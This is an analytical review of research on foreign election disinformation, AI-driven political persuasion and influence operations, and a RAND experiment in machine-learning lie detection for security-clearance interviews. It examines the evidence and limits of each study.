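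Most participants assumed that Americans had made the memes, and most reacted badly when they learned that the memes were foreign. To explain the reaction, Posard told the National Press Foundation that "nobody likes a foreign adversary showing up to Thanksgiving dinner" to start family fights. He said partisans were happy to attack the other side but did not want Russia or China telling them to hate it. The participants' reaction is consistent with the labelling result in the experiment.

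The announcement came from the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect election systems. Most participants liked its general, non-partisan warning, partly because it came from an official authority. The warning seemed particularly relevant to them once they learned that they had just been looking at Russian memes. This is a drawback for a real campaign, because most viewers would see the warning without such a demonstration. The team also did not test whether the warning helped people tell Russian posts from American ones. This matters because someone who becomes suspicious of every angry meme will wrongly dismiss many that Americans wrote.

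Posard and colleagues recommended that California monitor social media well before each election, that federal and state officials issue simple warnings, and that the state work with platforms to label foreign political content. Labels have the best experimental support of the three but are the hardest to provide, because someone must first establish that a post is Russian, and the team's own search of Twitter had ended without a firm attribution. General warnings don't require attribution, which is a good reason to use them despite the weaker evidence.

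The federal agencies behind the tested warning have since cut back this work. The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force's investigations had included one into an "overseas police station" whose operators targeted Chinese Americans running for local office, according to the Brennan Center. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the task force in a memo of 5 February 2025. Later that month CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, ordered a pause in the agency's election security work pending a review, and CISA put some election staff on leave.

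Trust in official statements about elections had also become more partisan. *The 2024 U.S. Election, Trust, and Technology* (Posard, Helmus and colleagues, 2024) cited a survey in which 30 per cent of Americans attributed Biden's 2020 victory to fraud. By 2026, Protect Democracy, an advocacy group critical of the Trump administration, was advising readers in *Foreign interference in American elections, explained* that White House claims of foreign interference were more likely to be attempts to discredit elections than genuine warnings. California could still issue its own announcement, as the RAND team had suggested, but it would have to find out whether voters trust a state agency as much as the participants had trusted the FBI and CISA.

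## Artificial intelligence: manipulation at scale and automated lie detection

In Russia's 2016 campaign, operatives made about 80,000 Facebook posts over two years, apparently typing most of them by hand. Roughly 126 million Americans may have seen the posts. Paul and Posard suggested in *Artificial Intelligence and the Manufacturing of Reality* (January 2020) that automation could reach as many people in days or weeks, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The essay appeared in The Strategy Bridge, an online journal about strategy and military affairs.

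### The predicted loop

The essay starts from the Thomas theorem, an old principle of sociology: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." People act on their understanding of a situation, even when it is wrong. For example, if enough depositors wrongly believe a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and may cause it to fail. A propagandist can therefore influence people's actions by changing only their beliefs.

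Paul and Posard cite a 2016 survey as evidence that people are easy to mislead. A third of the Americans surveyed said the government was concealing what it knew about the "North Dakota Crash", an event the survey's researchers had made up. This is weak evidence of gullibility, because someone who thinks officials hide most things could agree without believing anything about North Dakota. It is better evidence of a general distrust that a manipulator could use.

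Paul and Posard expected an adversary such as Russia to gather personal data, including purchases, searches, photographs and credit histories, from data brokers, hackers and its own collection. It would tailor messages with this data, test them on social media, revise them based on the results and send the improved versions to the same people and others like them. The responses would supply data for the next round. Operators already did much of this by hand, and Paul and Posard thought artificial intelligence would make it almost instantaneous.

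They compared this with the methods of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. From around the 1970s, its officers broke into people's homes to move the furniture or turn off the clocks, and sent compromising photographs to their relatives, until the victims could no longer make sense of their lives. Each victim required careful research, as did many Russian uses of reflexive control, and Paul and Posard feared that data and automation would remove this limit.

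But such a loop only improves what its operator can measure. On social media, an operator can see which messages people click, share or answer, but not whether they have come to dislike their neighbours or will vote differently. The studies of Russian trolls on Twitter suggest that a system that learned from clicks might just become very good at attracting people who already agreed with its messages.

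The authors used the generative adversarial network (GAN), one of the techniques behind deepfakes, as their model for how a machine might learn from people's reactions. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator produces imitations of the training data, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated pictures and estimates which are real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. After many rounds, the generated faces can be good enough to fool people as well.

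The essay compares the public to the discriminator in a GAN. Social bots try out messages on people, and the system uses their responses to produce more effective ones. The analogy captures this feedback but not the discriminator's role, which is to detect fakes and get better at it as the generator improves. Someone who angrily shares a post is not judging whether it is genuine and gets no practice at doing so. The process is closer to an advertiser testing several versions of an advert. If the public did improve like a discriminator, manipulation would get harder over time, and the forecast would be less alarming.

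### What personal tailoring adds

The main technology to arrive was the large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to write and hold conversations. Paul and Posard had mentioned natural language processing and bots that chat like people, so they foresaw how the technology would be used better than how it would work. Language models also let researchers test parts of the loop separately.

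*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. The table shows how much each change to the chatbot added.

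| Change to the chatbot | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving it personal information about the user | 0.43 |
| Selecting replies by predicted effect, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting replies by predicted effect, open models | 2.32 |

Personal information thus added only about a twentieth of the average effect, and no method of using it added more than one point. The test-and-refine part of the loop did better. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about six points to nine, matching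 a leading commercial model of 2024. However, this was only one round of learning, and it relied on people reporting their opinions, which a propagandist on social media can't count on.

The results also conflict with the essay's emphasis on emotional weaknesses. The chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and did worse when told to appeal to a person's moral values than when simply told to be persuasive. Changing your mind after hearing new facts is sensible if the facts are true, but the chatbots' claims were often inaccurate. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, more than most people could check during a nine-minute chat. Under the same instruction, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

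Research on tailoring is less settled than this one large study suggests. A review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, and that messages matched to people's personalities or values can outperform generic ones, while other large studies found little benefit. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), personalising letters to parents about climate change increased neither support for climate policies nor willingness to donate. Results may differ because studies used different kinds of data. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), some tailored messages to demographics and others to people's initial preferences, and deeper traits such as personality may work better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

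Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models a person's initial opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. Paul and Posard had imagined tailoring based on credit histories, private searches and viewing habits. No one has shown that such data would add little, but their forecast requires tailoring to make a large difference, and so far there is not much evidence that it does.

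Their case for the technology's general persuasive power is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) analysed 16,088 conversations and found that leading models changed political attitudes more than human experts did, including professional canvassers. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots were also more persuasive than human advocates (0.203 scale points against 0.135), though the humans appeared in videos of 30 to 60 seconds and could not respond to viewers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found an effect on behaviour as well. In its experiments with 14,779 British adults, conversations with a chatbot made people more likely to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses.

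Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured for GPT-4o remained after a month. But their participants had agreed to take part and were paid. It is unclear how many people would ordinarily spend nine minutes discussing politics with an unfamiliar bot, and this may limit the loop more than any weakness in the technology. A chatbot that people already use every day would not have this problem. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for five days, and found that repeated use changed how close and useful it seemed more than personalisation did. That study concerned advice, not propaganda, but it suggests that familiarity deserves at least as much attention as data.

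### The campaigns of 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two real campaigns that had used ChatGPT. In one, a Russian group set up the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America with an invented head named Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the group hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for and who produced much of the centre's published research themselves. The group used ChatGPT to forge documents and write scripts for fake recordings. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny.

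The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian campaign a 4 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*).

These ratings support Paul and Posard's warning that adversaries would use artificial intelligence to manipulate the public, but neither campaign operated as they had predicted. OpenAI found it striking that both "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with artificial intelligence making some of the work easier. The Russians relied on an old-fashioned front organisation and the Iranians on persuading editors. The Iranians also posted batches of AI-written social media comments, which most resembled the bots in the essay,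 but these got few likes or replies.

However, OpenAI can only see what people do with its own models, so a group that ran a downloadable model on its own computers could test and refine messages without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI's earlier report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that such groups may use several models at different stages of their work. The predicted loop may therefore exist, but the most successful campaigns OpenAI has reported worked without it.

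### Would the proposed remedies work?

Paul and Posard aimed their remedies at fake accounts, because propagandists need a way to distribute their messages whatever technology they use to write them. They suggested that the government set standards for checking users' identities, then fine social media companies that fail to meet them or give tax breaks to those that do. Another option was to tax companies for each new account. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, could make listed companies report how many of their users are authentic. Companies could also charge a small fee to open an account, which would leave a payment trail for investigators. They admitted that companies had little reason to do this voluntarily, since more accounts bring in more advertising revenue whether or not people run them.

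At one dollar per account, 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000, which could ruin a spammer's profits but would hardly trouble a government. A fee would still be useful because most of the deceptive networks Meta caught around the 2020 election were run for money. Identity checks would do more against states. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used fabricated American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several platforms. Such an operation would be much harder if each account needed a verified person behind it. The drawback is that dissidents and whistleblowers have good reasons to hide their names, and the essay says only that legitimate users would suffer minimal inconvenience.

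None of these measures would have stopped the campaigns that OpenAI rated most highly. The Social Research Center had real employees, and the Iranian articles reached readers through real publications. Insisting on a video call with each new contributor may help editors more in such cases than charging a fee, at least until fake video is good enough to fool them.

### An experiment in detecting lies

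Two years after the essay, Posard worked on using artificial intelligence to catch people who deceive the government. The US government investigates people's backgrounds before giving them access to secrets, and the interviews take up a lot of investigators' time. RAND's *Looking for Lies* (2022) tested whether machine learning could identify deceptive answers in simulated interviews. Posard wrote it with Christian Johnson, Julia Melin, Emily Ellinger and Hilary Reininger, and the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of federal vetting, sponsored the work.

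*Sweet Little Lies*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the experiment. The team had 103 people read about Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency secrets in 2013. Some read a news report and others a memo marked as sensitive. The researchers told 58 participants to lie about what they had read and 45 to tell the truth. Former FBI agents then interviewed them by video or text chat, asking them to recall the whole story, describe sights and sounds in it, say how they had felt while reading and add anything they had left out.

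Software transcribed the videos, and people corrected the transcripts. The researchers then trained four kinds of model on the text. The easiest to understand is one that counts common words in each transcript, for instance 30 uses of "I" and four of "you", and learns which counts are typical of liars.

| Model | What it uses | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | How often common words occur | 76 |
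| Chat and video word counts | The same, for chat and video transcripts | 72 |
| Linguistic stance | Categories of words, such as uncertainty or anger | 64 |
| Metadata | Features such as speaking pace and word length | 63 |

These figures are less impressive given that a program that always answered "lying" would be right 56 per cent of the time, since 58 of the 103 participants were lying. With a sample of this size, the margin of error is about plus or minus eight percentage points for the best result and nine for the two lowest. The word-count model is clearly more accurate than always answering "lying", but the stance and metadata models may not be. The team found no statistically significant difference in metadata between liars and truth-tellers.

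ASIS International gives no details of how the team validated the models, and the method could affect the results considerably. A model trained on many word counts from only 103 people can easily learn accidental patterns, so researchers need to test it on people whose transcripts were not used in training. The usual method with small samples is cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold back a few participants, train on the rest and test on those held back. A model tested on its own training data would often score far above 76 per cent, so the team probably did use separate data. Even so, choosing the best of four models after seeing their scores slightly overstates its accuracy.

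The words that distinguished liars may not be reliable either. Truth-tellers said "I" more often, while liars said "you" more and used more uncertain words such as "maybe". The uncertain words fit the theory that lying is mentally tiring, since a liar has to invent a story and suppress the real one. But the researchers acknowledged that other studies had found the opposite for "you", which suggests that the pattern depends partly on the questions and the story.

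Accuracy may also depend on gender. When the team trained separate models for men and women, the models for men were more accurate. Men used "I" more when telling the truth and less when lying, and women were more likely to refer to Snowden as a "man". All the interviewers were men, so women may have been reacting to them rather than to the task of lying. Splitting 103 people by gender also leaves only about 50 in each group, too few to measure the gap well. About a quarter of real clearance applicants are women, however, and most investigators are men. Notes de Seguretat's *Identifying lies to improve security* (2022), a summary on a Catalan government blog, includes the researchers' warning that misuse of such tools could create unfair differences in who gets a clearance.

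Posard told ASIS International that the study showed "these tools can work in a controlled environment", and that he hoped others would repeat it with more people. He said the old system "should not be scrapped" and wanted the models to support investigators, not replace them. An applicant might first answer questions by chat or video, a model would flag possible problems, and a human investigator would follow them up.

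### Why a flag would usually be wrong

In the experiment more than half of the participants were lying. The proportion among real applicants is unknown but presumably much lower, and this changes what a flag means. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applicants lie and that the model is right 76 per cent of the time for both liars and truthful people. It will flag about 15 of the 20 liars, but also about 235 of the 980 truthful applicants. The chance that a flagged applicant is lying is therefore

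(0.76 × 0.02) / (0.76 × 0.02 + 0.24 × 0.98) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 per cent. With the experiment's mixture of liars and truth-tellers, the same model would be right about 80 per cent of the time when it flagged someone. For half the flags to be correct among the 1,000 applicants, the model would have to clear more than 98 per cent of the truthful ones.

Under these assumptions, a flagged applicant is still three times as likely to be lying as the average applicant (6 per cent compared with 2 per cent). A flag could help an investigator decide whom to ask an extra question, provided that the question takes little time and the flag doesn't count against the applicant, but it would be a very bad reason to refuse a clearance. The 750 people without a flag would include about five liars. If investigators questioned this group less thoroughly because the model hadn't flagged them, they could miss some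 liars whom the old system would have caught.

Later studies found similar accuracies. In *Detecting Deception through Linguistic Cues*, Loconte, Maldera and colleagues used 62 interview transcripts and found that language-processing models were right 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for expert judges and 54.7 per cent for lay people. In *Deception Detection in Dyadic Exchanges Using Multimodal Machine Learning*, Samuels, Rugolon and colleagues (2025) recorded the voices and faces of Swedish pairs in which one person lied or told the truth to the other. Their best result, 71 per cent, required data from both the speaker and the listener. These studies support the RAND team's view that software can detect things that people miss.

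They don't show that it would do so in a clearance interview. Samuels and colleagues caution that a model's ability usually depends on the situation in which it was trained, and that many models detect heightened emotion rather than lying itself. An innocent applicant whose career depends on the interview may well be more nervous than a student lying about a news story. Real lies also tend to be mixed with truth. *When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte, 2025) presents a set of such statements for researchers to study. If an applicant describes ten years of travel accurately but leaves out one meeting with a foreign official, the transcript will be almost entirely honest, and a model that counts words across the whole interview has little chance of detecting the omission.

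The US government is also bringing artificial intelligence into other parts of vetting. In June 2026, Mark Nehmer of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon's main agency for background investigations, said AI could cut parts of the process from "months to hours", according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. He described systems that make "little tiny decisions" and pass the evidence to a human analyst. Nehmer didn't name the systems or mention lie detection, and there is no sign that the plans stem from the RAND study.

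Nehmer's and Posard's plans both leave the final decision to a person, but that protects applicants only if the person can tell when the machine is wrong. An analyst who receives a record of an undeclared debt can check it with the bank. If a model's only finding is that an applicant's choice of words resembles a liar's, the analyst has nothing comparable to check and has to investigate the applicant's answers from the beginning.
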